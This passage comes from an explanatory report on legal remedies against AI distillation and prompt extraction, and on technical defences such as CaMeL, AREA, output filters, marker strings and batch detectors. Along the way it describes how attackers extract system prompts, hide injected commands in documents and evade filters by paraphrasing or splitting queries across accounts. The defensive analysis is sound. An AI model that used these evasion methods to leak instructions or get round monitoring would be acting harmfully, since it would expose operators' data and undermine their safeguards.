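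xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted secrets about Grok 4 because it was behind in reinforcement learning. On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case permanently. She held that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that nothing suggested OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential or that its engineers knew he might have done so, as Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reports. OpenAI said that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li denies wrongdoing in a separate suit by xAI.

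An AI company suing over extraction might find it easier to link its rival to the secret, because the rival's own staff may have sent the queries. Under the DTSA, acquiring a secret by improper means is misappropriation even if the rival never uses it. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's requests to specific researchers. If a judge accepted that the researchers were acting for DeepSeek and that they obtained a secret, Anthropic could sue without first proving what DeepSeek trained.

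The connection is weaker if an employee acted alone or if the rival bought data from someone else. The company would then have to show that the rival directed the extraction, or knew or should have known where the data came from. To win substantial damages, the company also needs evidence that the rival used the trade secrets. The xAI case ended before anyone had to produce such evidence, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden points out in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

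### Why copyright gives little help

Copyright probably doesn't protect most of the text a distiller collects. Unlike trade-secret law, it doesn't require secrecy, but American copyright law does require a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal to register a picture whose applicant had named a machine as its only author. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt doesn't normally give a person enough control to become the author of the result.

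Even if an answer did have an author, the AI company might not own the rights. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign any rights it has in an answer to the customer. Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts, methods or style that a student model learns from it. A rival could also argue that training is fair use, as American AI companies do when authors sue them.

A system prompt is different because people usually write it. Under copyright, its owner could object if a rival copied it word for word, but not if the rival expressed the same rules in its own words. The copyright half of *Compulife* shows how little of a copied work copyright can protect. Brasher notes that, by Compulife's count, the competitors had copied 84% of its code, but the trial judge found only 27 of the 347 lines, about 8%, both copied and protectable. The judge found the rest obvious, standard in the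 industry or one of very few ways to do the job. The Eleventh Circuit largely agreed, but told the trial court to consider whether the arrangement of the code as a whole deserved protection.

### What can a court order?

If an owner wins under the DTSA, the court can issue an injunction against further use of the secret. In exceptional cases, it can instead let the defendant keep using the secret and pay a royalty. The owner can also recover its own losses and any profit the defendant made from the secret that isn't already counted in those losses. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition, for a maximum total of three times the original damages.

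The *Compulife* judge awarded the maximum. The defendants had received $75,819.00 for sales leads and $108,406.87 in commissions, and he required them to give up both:

$$75{,}819.00 + 108{,}406.87 = 184{,}225.87 \text{ dollars}$$

He then added twice that amount, $368,451.74, for a total of $552,677.61. Each of the four defendants was liable for the whole sum, however small his part. The judge banned them from using the data. But he awarded nothing for lost licence fees, which he considered too speculative, or for the time Compulife's programmer spent investigating, because that was part of the programmer's job.

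Copying a model usually benefits the copier mainly by saving research costs, and courts disagree about whether the owner can recover those savings as damages. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the federal appeals court in New York threw out a $285 million award for avoided development costs because TriZetto still had its secret and an injunction had stopped Syntel from using it further. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia had allowed such damages in a 2022 case under Pennsylvania law. An AI company would face the same problem as TriZetto, since its model still works after somebody copies it.

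The DTSA lets a court require "affirmative actions" to protect a secret. Although the Act doesn't mention deleting models, a judge could probably use this power to order a company to delete extracted prompts, reasoning traces and models trained on them. The Federal Trade Commission has obtained similar orders under consumer-protection law, including one in 2021 that made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with users' pictures. A judge might hesitate to destroy a model if the disputed data made up only a small part of its training. If the company that trained the model has already published the weights, deleting its own copy won't remove anyone else's.

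A court can also order the authorities to seize property without warning the defendant, but only in extraordinary circumstances. The owner has to show that the defendant has the secret and would hide or destroy it if warned.

A defendant who misappropriates a trade secret wilfully and maliciously may also have to pay the owner's legal fees. A company that sues in bad faith may have to pay the defendant's fees, which is a risk for anyone who treats ordinary benchmarking as theft. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

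Individuals can face orders too. The US District Court for the Northern District of California barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other xAI competitor until xAI confirmed that its conditions had been met. The DTSA doesn't let a judge stop someone from taking a job altogether, but it allows conditions on the job if there is evidence of a threat to the secret.

### Can later users be liable?

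A company can be liable for a trade secret that someone else stole. It misappropriates the secret if it acquires it, or uses or discloses it without consent, while knowing or having reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means. If the transcripts that SenseTime allegedly bought contained a trade secret, SenseTime could be liable even if it hadn't sent the queries itself. Anthropic would have to show that SenseTime knew or had reason to know that the sellers had obtained the transcripts improperly.

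A business that only runs a distilled model is in a safer position. In *Silvaco*, Intel had used software that another company allegedly built with stolen source code. The California court held that running the finished program wasn't use of the secret code, just as eating a pie isn't use of the recipe. By the same reasoning, a shop that runs Alibaba's Qwen as a customer-service assistant isn't using whatever secrets may have gone into Qwen's training. The shop would be less protected if it obtained the extracted training data itself, or if the model output a secret that the shop then used.

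A buyer that innocently acquired a secret may still become liable if it keeps using the secret after learning that it was stolen. The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 named several suspected distillers, which might help an owner argue that later buyers of extracted data had reason to know where it came from. But the advisory's mistakes about dates would give those buyers grounds to question it.

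### Criminal penalties

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes some trade-secret theft a crime. It distinguishes theft for a foreign government from theft for commercial gain:

| Offence | Maximum for a person | Maximum fine for an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, for a foreign government or its agent | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
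| Theft of trade secrets, for anyone else's economic benefit | 10 years in prison and a fine | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

The value of a secret includes the research costs that the thief avoided. If a company avoided $50 million in research costs, its fine could reach $150 million. Courts can also order forfeiture, destruction of property and restitution.

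Prosecutors have to prove more than a private company that sues. For commercial theft, they must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the theft would injure the owner. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. The American advisory's statement that Chinese officials were "likely" aware of distillation doesn't prove that the defendant had this intent or knowledge.

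The criminal provisions cover attempts and conspiracies. A rival whose extraction attempts all fail hasn't acquired a secret and wouldn't owe damages for misappropriation under the DTSA, but prosecutors could in principle charge it with attempted theft. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the rival was trying to steal a trade secret and not just testing a chatbot.

The clearest criminal cases about AI still involve insiders. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft for copying confidential files from Google's network. In a distillation case, a prosecutor would first have to prove that the model's answers contained a secret.

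### How far does an American judgment reach?

The DTSA applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court in Chicago applied this rule to Hytera, a Chinese radio maker whose engineers had taken Motorola's files in Malaysia. Hytera had promoted the resulting products at American trade shows, and the court held that this was enough for Motorola to recover damages for Hytera's sales abroad. Sending queries to servers in the United States, or selling a copied model there, might also count as such an act.

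The court also needs authority over the foreign company. Terms of use that send disputes to a California court can provide that authority if the company accepted them, but acceptance is harder to show if the company bought access from a reseller.

Collecting the money may be harder still. In the 2022 case in Philadelphia, the American company PPG won a judgment of about $26 million against Jiangsu Tie Mao Glass, a Chinese company that had ignored the lawsuit until the court was about to rule against it. But the United States and China have no treaty that requires them to enforce each other's civil judgments. Alibaba has investors and customers in the United States, so it has more to lose than a start-up with no assets there.

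The US International Trade Commission can block imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets, but it probably couldn't block downloads of a copied model. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical articles, not electronic transmissions. The commission could perhaps still block a device with the copied model inside.

### The European Union, Britain and China

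Laws elsewhere define trade secrets in much the same way but differ on reverse engineering and penalties:

| Place | Reverse engineering | Damages | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Lawful unless a valid duty restricts it | Compensation | Depends on the country |
| United Kingdom | Generally lawful for products on open sale | Compensation | No general offence; 14 years if for a foreign power |
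| China | Lawful for products obtained openly | Up to five times the ordinary amount in serious, malicious cases | 10 years; up to 15 if for a foreign organisation |

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows anyone to study or test a publicly available product. It also allows someone who lawfully possesses a product to do so, unless a valid legal duty restricts them. It isn't clear which rule applies to a chatbot that anyone can use after accepting terms. If the second rule applies, a contractual ban on extraction would matter more in Europe than it did in *Aqua Connect*. The directive also forbids acquiring secrets by conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which could include using fake accounts.

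The directive reaches further than *Silvaco* when someone sells a product made with a stolen secret. It forbids selling or importing goods that significantly benefit from the secret if the seller knew or should have known about the theft. A European court could order a company to withdraw or destroy such goods. It is uncertain whether downloadable weights count as "goods".

Britain adopted the directive's definition and remedies in 2018 and kept its older law of confidence. In *Mars v. Teknowledge* (1999), an English judge held that a company hadn't breached any duty of confidence by decrypting the software in a coin-checking machine, because Mars had sold the machine on the open market. An AI rival might use this case to defend decoding hidden reasoning, although Mars's buyers owned their machines and AI customers only rent access. British copyright law also protects some works without a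 human author, which could help protect model outputs, but the government has consulted on removing that protection.

Since October 2025, China's competition law has specifically prohibited a business from obtaining and using another's lawfully held data by fraud or by evading technical controls, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. The data doesn't have to be secret, so the rule may fit distillation through fake accounts better than the DTSA does. Chinese courts have also protected models themselves. In 2025 a Beijing court ruled for the video app Douyin against a competitor whose photo filter used a model with nearly the same structure and parameters. That case involved copying a model, so it doesn't settle whether training on a model's answers is unlawful. An American developer could in principle sue a Chinese distiller in China, where the distiller's assets are,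 but it would have to give a Chinese court the evidence behind its accusations.

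## How can a company keep its instructions and data from leaking?

A company can sue only after a leak, and the law on extracted prompts is unsettled, so the company needs defences in place beforehand. The most reliable ones limit what a leak can expose. Training and filters are less reliable because they depend on the model behaving as intended or the software recognising an attack.

### Where official guidance agrees

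The NCSC, OWASP and NIST all advise developers to plan for prompt injections that succeed. In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that injection may never be fully preventable because models don't separate instructions from data. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning programs that an outsider can manipulate into misusing their privileges. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

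In the August 2026 edition of its list of top risks, OWASP likewise tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's boundary between instructions, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) also advises designers to assume that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text, since current mitigations don't give full protection.

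OWASP ranks prompt injection first, although recorded incidents alone wouldn't put it in the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies defending heavily against it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but attacks could also be rarer than security staff fear. Limiting the damage makes sense either way, because most of the models that Serpa and colleagues tested leaked their secret.

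### Keeping secrets and permissions outside the model

OWASP tells developers to move credentials, database names and permission rules out of the prompt and into systems that the model can't access directly, because a model can't reveal what it never receives. The 2026 edition extends this advice to everything in the hidden context, including the descriptions of the tools a model can call, according to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*. A tool's description should cover how to use the tool but not who may use it.

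OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt includes a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer can exceed it by getting the model to ignore that instruction. Payment software that checks every transaction would enforce the limit even after a customer had extracted the prompt and learned what the limit was.

Document stores need the same treatment. The search software should take the user's identity from the login and search only the documents that person may read. Telling the model to withhold the other documents is much weaker, because the model has already received them. Respan (2026), which sells AI testing tools, notes in its summary of OWASP's list that a store shared between customers can return one customer's documents to another if the search ignores permissions. This can happen without prompt injection.

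David C recommends a stricter rule for assistants that read outsiders' text. The rule, which comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to any file the stranger couldn't open, which would have stopped EchoLeak. But the assistant would also be unable to answer the stranger's question from the company's files. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record.

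These protections also depend on the surrounding software being written correctly. In July 2026, OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026) described a flaw in Open WebUI, a program that gives people a chat interface to AI models. When ordinary users logged in, the program sent them administrators' system prompts in a routine web request, so nobody had to trick the model. Programmers can fix a bug like this completely, which they can't do with prompt injection.

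### Redesigning a medical assistant

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to clinics. It rents the model and licenses a store of 10,000 passages from medical journals. Over two years, its staff have put everything they needed into the system prompt, so one leak would give a rival all of it. The company could move most of the contents elsewhere:

| In the old prompt | Where it goes | What a full leak of the new prompt reveals |
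|---|---|---|
| The publisher's access key | The server that runs searches | Nothing |
| Rules on which clinics may read which journals | Code that checks the clinic's login | Nothing |
| Dose adjustments written by the company's pharmacists | A calculator that the model can call | The calculator's name and inputs |
| 40 worked examples | A private store, from which the server picks two for each question | Two examples |
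| Role, tone and answer format | It stays in the prompt | All of it |

A doctor then asks for the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with poor kidney function. The server identifies the clinic from the login, chooses two relevant examples and sends them to the model with the short prompt and the question. The model outputs requests for a search and a calculation. The server adds the publisher's key, searches only the journals that the clinic has paid for, and runs the calculator. The model receives five passages and a dose, and writes the answer.

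If the doctor works for a rival and extracts the whole context, the rival gets some instructions on tone, two examples, and passages that the clinic could already read. A competent writer could replace the instructions in a day or so. To get all 40 examples, the rival would need at least 20 successful extractions, with questions varied enough to bring up different examples each time.

The redesign doesn't make the product impossible to copy. A rival could send the calculator many combinations of drug and patient and work out the pharmacists' rules from the results. It could also collect the journal passages. If the company let each account retrieve 50 new passages a day, one account would need at least

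$$\frac{10{,}000}{50} = 200 \text{ days}$$

to get them all, though a rival with several accounts would be faster. The company also gives up some convenience. Its pharmacists used to change a rule by editing a sentence, and now a programmer has to change the calculator and test it. In return, the company has better evidence of reasonable measures if it ever sues over a trade secret.

### Separating instructions from untrusted text

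The redesigned assistant is still vulnerable if it reads referral letters from outsiders and can send messages. CaMeL, a system published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, separates those two jobs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how it uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns only information in a fixed format.

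For example, a doctor asks the assistant to summarise a referral letter and send the summary to Dr Lee. Without reading the letter, the privileged model plans to have it summarised, look up Dr Lee's address in the clinic's directory, and send the summary. The quarantined model then reads the letter and writes the summary, but it can't call any tools. If the letter contains a hidden command to send the patient's file to an outsider, no step in the plan carries it out.

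CaMeL's software also labels each piece of information with its source and the people who may receive it, and checks the labels before every tool call. If the plan had taken Lee's address from the letter, the label would show that it came from an untrusted source, and the software could block the message.

An injection can still corrupt the summary. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF with a fake system instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The assistant might repeat the instruction in its summary, and an employee might follow it. Information can also escape indirectly. If a plan fetches a web page once for each of a patient's diagnoses, the website's owner can count the diagnoses. CaMeL also assumes the user is honest, so it isn't designed to stop a customer from asking for the system prompt.

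Agents protected by CaMeL complete fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller report that agents using it completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common test of agents' security, but agents without it fail some tasks too. Debenedetti and colleagues' revised figures were 77% with CaMeL and 84% without any defence. CaMeL also roughly doubles the number of model calls. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds, based on the speed of GPT-4, which is now an old model.

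They propose applying the strictest checks only to actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as sending email. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check. This should let agents complete more tasks, but the success rate they cite for such tiered rules comes from tests of conventional access controls, not of CaMeL.

### Training a model to put the operator first

Developers can train a model to obey the system prompt when a user or a document contradicts it. This training makes attacks fail more often in every product built on the model. It may partly explain why the newest models from the leading American companies did better than slightly older ones in Serpa and colleagues' tests, though the newer models differ in many other ways. The training doesn't reliably stop attacks that imitate a trusted source, such as the forged reasoning in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

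A company that rents a closed model usually can't retrain it this way, so it adds secrecy instructions to the prompt. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, tested reminders placed before and after the user's text on four small open models. Two automated attacks recovered exact copies of 73–95% of the prompts without any defence and 22–93% with the reminders. *PSM* (2025) describes a way to tune protective wording automatically by querying the model, without access to its weights.

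Companies that run their own model have more options. Yang and colleagues had traced leaks to the model's attention shifting from the secrecy instruction to the attacker's request. Their defence, AREA, adds a short series of learned numbers after the instruction to draw attention back to it. They adjust these numbers partly by reducing

$$-\log \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{usr}}},$$

where $A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention on each token of the secrecy instruction when the model starts its answer, and $A_{\text{usr}}$ is the average on each token of the user's text. The value is about 0.69 if the instruction gets half as much attention as the user's text, and −0.69 if it gets twice as much. The training also teaches the model to give a fixed refusal to extraction attempts, and penalises changes to its ordinary answers. It takes about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end processor.

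Yang and colleagues compared AREA with two defences that replace the written prompt altogether. PromptObfuscation and SysVec both turn it into learned numbers that nobody can read as text. Another model scored leakage and the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for the open model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
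|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Replacing the prompt almost stopped the leaks but made the product noticeably worse for honest users, because the learned numbers didn't capture everything in the original instructions. AREA reduced quality much less because it leaves the written prompt in place.

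AREA did worse against persistent attackers. In the hardest test, software compared each attempt with the real prompt and kept the best ones, help a real attacker wouldn't have. After 90 rounds, the leaked text scored about 0.67 for similarity in meaning to the prompt, though most of it was paraphrase. A paraphrase may be enough for a rival that wants the rules rather than the wording.

### Filtering answers and questions

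An output filter compares each answer with the system prompt and removes or blocks matching text. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, a simple filter cut the share of prompts copied exactly from 73–95% to 0–19%. The answers' similarity in meaning to the prompts fell less, from 0.81–0.99 to 0.33–0.63, while the best defences in the same tests reduced it to 0.25 or lower. Because the filter matches words, an attacker can get around it by having the model translate or paraphrase the prompt.

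This kind of filter works better for licensed documents. The medical company's publisher would probably object most to long verbatim passages, which a filter can easily find by comparing the answer with the passages the server has just retrieved. The company could allow short quotations and block longer ones.

A more elaborate filter, PromptKeeper, uses a statistical test to judge whether an answer contains information from the prompt. If the test indicates a leak, PromptKeeper generates a new answer using a dummy prompt. Nayan and colleagues found that it almost eliminated exact copies, but they didn't measure the quality of ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues measured quality on Llama-3.1-8B, where PromptKeeper's answers scored 5.57, compared with 7.64 for a secrecy instruction alone. They attribute the drop to false alarms, since ordinary answers varied more than the test allowed for.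 PromptKeeper's leakage score was also high, at 5.85. The two teams used different attacks and models, so a company would have to test PromptKeeper on its own product.

Some companies use a second language model as a guard. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that a small guard model can't solve but the main model can. A guard as capable as the main model would make every query slower and more expensive.

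Filters on incoming questions have similar weaknesses. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Nayan and colleagues' detector, AdvGuard, instead checks each question for signs of extraction and then looks for groups of related questions in the same session. It caught 91–100% of the attack queries mixed into ordinary traffic. PromptGuard, which examines questions one at a time, caught only about 35% of one attack's queries.

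AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of honest questions, although the rate was below 1% in most of the tests with mixed traffic. Even a low rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million questions are extraction attempts. At the highest rate, the detector would flag

$$999{,}000 \times 0.034 \approx 34{,}000$$

honest questions and at most 1,000 attacks. At 1%, it would still flag about 10,000 honest ones. In the tests, one question in ten was an attack, so false alarms were a much smaller share of the total. AdvGuard also isn't designed to catch attackers who spread their questions over several accounts, or injections hidden in documents.

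Published filters have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. They can still stop casual attempts and slow serious ones, which gives the company time to notice. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may reveal their early attempts. The logs will also contain confidential text, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

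### Detecting leaks with marker strings

A company can detect leaks by adding a marker, a long random string with no other purpose, to its system prompt. If the marker appears in an answer or in an online collection of leaked prompts, the company knows that someone extracted at least that part of the prompt. If each customer's prompt has a different marker, the company can also tell which account a leaked copy came from.

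Finding a marker is strong evidence of a leak, but markers can't stop a leak unless the company also blocks answers that contain them. Not finding a marker proves little, because the leaked text may not include it. Most paraphrases leave it out, and an attacker who recognises it can delete it before sharing the prompt.

The secret in Serpa and colleagues' experiment was a string of this kind, and the best models didn't reveal it when told to protect it. A company therefore shouldn't tell its model to protect the marker, because the model might then reveal the valuable instructions but leave out the string that would have exposed the leak.

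The medical company could similarly add a few invented passages to its document store, on topics no doctor would ask about. An account that retrieves several of them is probably trying to retrieve the whole store. The server would have to remove these passages before sending the search results to the model, so that no invented medical advice reaches a doctor.

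## How can large-scale copying be detected and made less useful?

Filters that protect a system prompt can't stop distillation. A company can try to identify customers who are copying its model, or make the model's answers less useful as training material. Either approach can also affect honest customers.

### Why a single query reveals so little

In February 2026, Anthropic published a prompt resembling ones that distillers had used at scale. It was an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. An honest analyst could easily have written it, and Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

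Repetition alone is weak evidence of copying. A bank that uses Claude to sort complaints may send the same instructions thousands of times a day. But the bank has no reason to spread that work over hundreds of accounts in different names, so links between accounts can reveal more than the requests do. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, as if software were dividing the work among them. Anthropic has built tools to detect such coordination, and others to recognise prompts that get Claude to write out reasoning for use as training data.

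### Identity checks, rate limits and shared signals

Identity checks make each account harder to open. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says distillers exploited most often. The stricter checks also apply to real students, researchers and founders, who may have more trouble proving who they are than an established company would.

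A check at sign-up can't stop someone who buys access from a reseller. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say Chinese developers also send requests through cloud platforms and through services that offer many companies' models in one place. These services automatically obscure details about the user, so the model's developer may see only the reseller.

Rate limits cap how much each account can use, which works well only if each customer has one account. In the campaign that Anthropic described to American senators in June, Alibaba allegedly used 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges over 45 days. The average account therefore made

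$$\frac{29{,}000{,}000}{25{,}000 \times 45} \approx 26$$

exchanges a day. A limit low enough to stop that account would also stop many people doing ordinary work. Use was probably uneven, so a higher limit might still have caught the busiest accounts.

The agencies recommend looking for use that doesn't fit the account. They say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which is cheaper than paying for each request. An AI company can look for subscriptions with far more use than one person would normally need, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. A programmer who leaves several agents running overnight might also show some of these signs.

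A copier that divides its requests among Claude, GPT and Gemini may not look suspicious to any one developer. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing can also spread mistakes, so a customer whose payment details are wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to several models.

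### Comparing traffic with normal use

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested a detector that judges queries in batches of 1,500 instead of one at a time. It needs a collection of past queries from honest users, but no examples of copying.

A small language model first converts every query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then gives each pair of queries a similarity score, which is 1 for identical queries and approaches 0 for very different ones. It compares the new batch $W$ with a reference batch $R$ of honest queries by calculating the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

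$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{WW} - 2\bar{k}_{RW}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{RR}$ is the average similarity between queries in the reference batch, $\bar{k}_{WW}$ is the average within the new batch, and $\bar{k}_{RW}$ is the average between the two batches. If honest queries have an average similarity of 0.30, a new honest batch would score about $0.30 + 0.30 - 2 \times 0.30 = 0$. A copier's queries on one subject might average 0.50 among themselves and 0.25 with the honest ones, for a score of $0.30 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.30$.

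To choose the threshold, the researchers compared honest batches with one another and took the score that 95% of the comparisons fell below. They then scored each new batch as the average of 20 comparisons. This average varies less than a single comparison, which is probably why the detector raised false alarms on far fewer than 5% of honest batches. These are the results from 14 pairings of copiers' queries with honest ones:

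| Share of the batch sent by a copier | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25%, 50% or all | 100% |

Six older detectors, adapted to the same test, wrongly flagged between 7.3% and 16.8% of honest batches. One of them caught more of the batches with 5% copying (70.5%), but it also flagged 14.2% of the honest ones.

Using the MMD detector on a real service would be harder. The average account in Anthropic's February report made fewer than 700 exchanges, too few to fill a batch of 1,500. But with only 100 queries per batch, the detector caught just 1.2% of the batches in which a copier had sent 5% of the queries. The company would have to combine accounts, and if it already knows which ones belong together, it has completed much of the search for the copier. If it doesn't know, the copier's queries are mixed with everyone else's. Anthropic's figures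 for Alibaba come to about 1.6 million exchanges a day, which would be about 0.3% of the traffic on a service that handles 500 million a day.

Some of the test pairings were also fairly easy to tell apart, because the honest users' queries were film reviews or news stories while the copier's came from Wikipedia. Honest users of a general chatbot ask about almost every subject.

The detector also needs reference data that contains only honest users' queries. When the researchers made copiers' queries 5% of that data, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of honest batches. A company could have this problem if a copying campaign had run undetected on its service for months.

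Copiers can choose queries that look more ordinary, but this may make the student model less accurate. In one test, it cut the detection rate for batches with 5% copying from 84% to 70%, and the student model's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 76% to 67%. Liu, Guo and Dong tried only two such strategies and warn that stronger ones may exist.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested the same detector on two kinds of copier. The detector flagged every batch from a copier that generated its questions from templates and the model's earlier answers, but none from a copier that took its questions from a collection made up mostly of real users' prompts. It raised no false alarms, but only four honest batches were tested. The batches had only 50 queries, which put the detector at a disadvantage, though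 larger batches may not help much if a copier's questions come from the same kind of source as everyone else's.

### How many flagged accounts are honest?

Even an accurate detector can mostly flag honest customers if copiers are rare. Suppose 2,000 of a company's 10 million accounts belong to copiers. The detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts. It flags

$$2{,}000 \times 0.95 + 9{,}998{,}000 \times 0.001 \approx 11{,}900$$

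accounts. Only 1,900 of these belong to copiers, or

$$\frac{1{,}900}{11{,}900} \approx 16\%.$$

If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban about five honest customers for each copier.

A second check could help a great deal. Suppose investigators look at payment details and confirm 90% of the flagged copiers, but also 1% of the flagged honest accounts. That leaves 1,710 copiers and about 100 honest customers, so 94% of the confirmed accounts belong to copiers. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a university laboratory that sends unusual questions may also pay for many accounts with one card, and could fail both.

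Repeated checks add more false alarms. The 0.3% rate that Liu, Guo and Dong report is per batch. An honest customer that sends one batch a week would have a

$$1 - 0.997^{52} \approx 14\%$$

chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if each week's result were independent. They probably wouldn't be. A customer with ordinary questions might never cause an alarm, while one with a specialised business might cause one every week.

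How cautious a company needs to be therefore depends on what it does with flagged accounts. Asking 10,000 honest customers for more identification annoys them but is easy to put right. Secretly giving them worse answers is more serious. Some companies avoid this problem by changing the answers for everybody, but every customer then bears any loss of quality.

### Withholding logits and reasoning

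Withholding logits makes distillation less efficient, because a student model learns less from text alone. It also prevents the simplest attacks on a model's last layer. But it can't prevent copying from text, which is how the campaigns Anthropic described worked, and it deprives honest developers of a convenient way to see how certain the model is of each word.

The experiments by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov showed that hiding a model's reasoning protects something more valuable. A company can usually hide the reasoning without making the answer less accurate, but customers then find it harder to see where a wrong answer came from.

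A model can also reveal its reasoning in ordinary work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in February 2026 that a copier can ask a model to grade another model's answer and explain the grade. The explanation shows how the model finds errors and weighs qualities of the answer. A teacher who asks for comments on a student's essay needs a similar explanation, so a company can't simply forbid such requests.

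Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine ways of changing or shortening answers. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 questions, and Jiang trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each altered set of answers. These are the strongest settings for each method:

| Change to the answers | Student's maths score | Student's programming score | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Maths score of the answers customers receive |
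|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Removing worked steps | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Removing the worked steps was the only change that greatly affected the student, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that the student's programming wasn't affected much because a program already contains the reasoning needed to learn from it. Paraphrasing didn't weaken the student but sometimes broke the customers' code, lowering its score from 98.8% to about 87%.

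The result for worked steps is suspicious, because the teacher had written its full answer before the software removed them. If the software had left the final answers intact, about 78% of the answers customers received should still have been correct, not 12.6%. It may have removed or damaged many final answers, in which case the student also trained on bad answers. Commercial models that hide their reasoning usually give the customer a complete answer, so Jiang's figures probably exaggerate both how well hiding the reasoning protects a model and how much it reduces accuracy for customers.

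The other results may understate what a defence can do. Jiang reports that the student trained without worked steps did substantially worse at mathematics than the same model before training, but does not give the earlier score. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov found that a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, without further training, scored 71.2% on a version of the same maths test. If Jiang's student started near that level, it learned little mathematics from the teacher, so a defence had little learning to prevent.

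### Choosing words that mislead a student

Anti-distillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the model picks each token. Several tokens are often acceptable, and the method favours those that would make a student model worse if it trained on them.

To estimate the harm from a token $v$, the company uses a stand-in for the rival's student. Training on $v$ changes the stand-in's weights so that it gives $v$ a higher probability. The company calculates whether the same change would raise the stand-in's error $\ell$ on a task such as mathematics:

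$$h(v) = \nabla \ell \cdot \nabla \log q(v)$$

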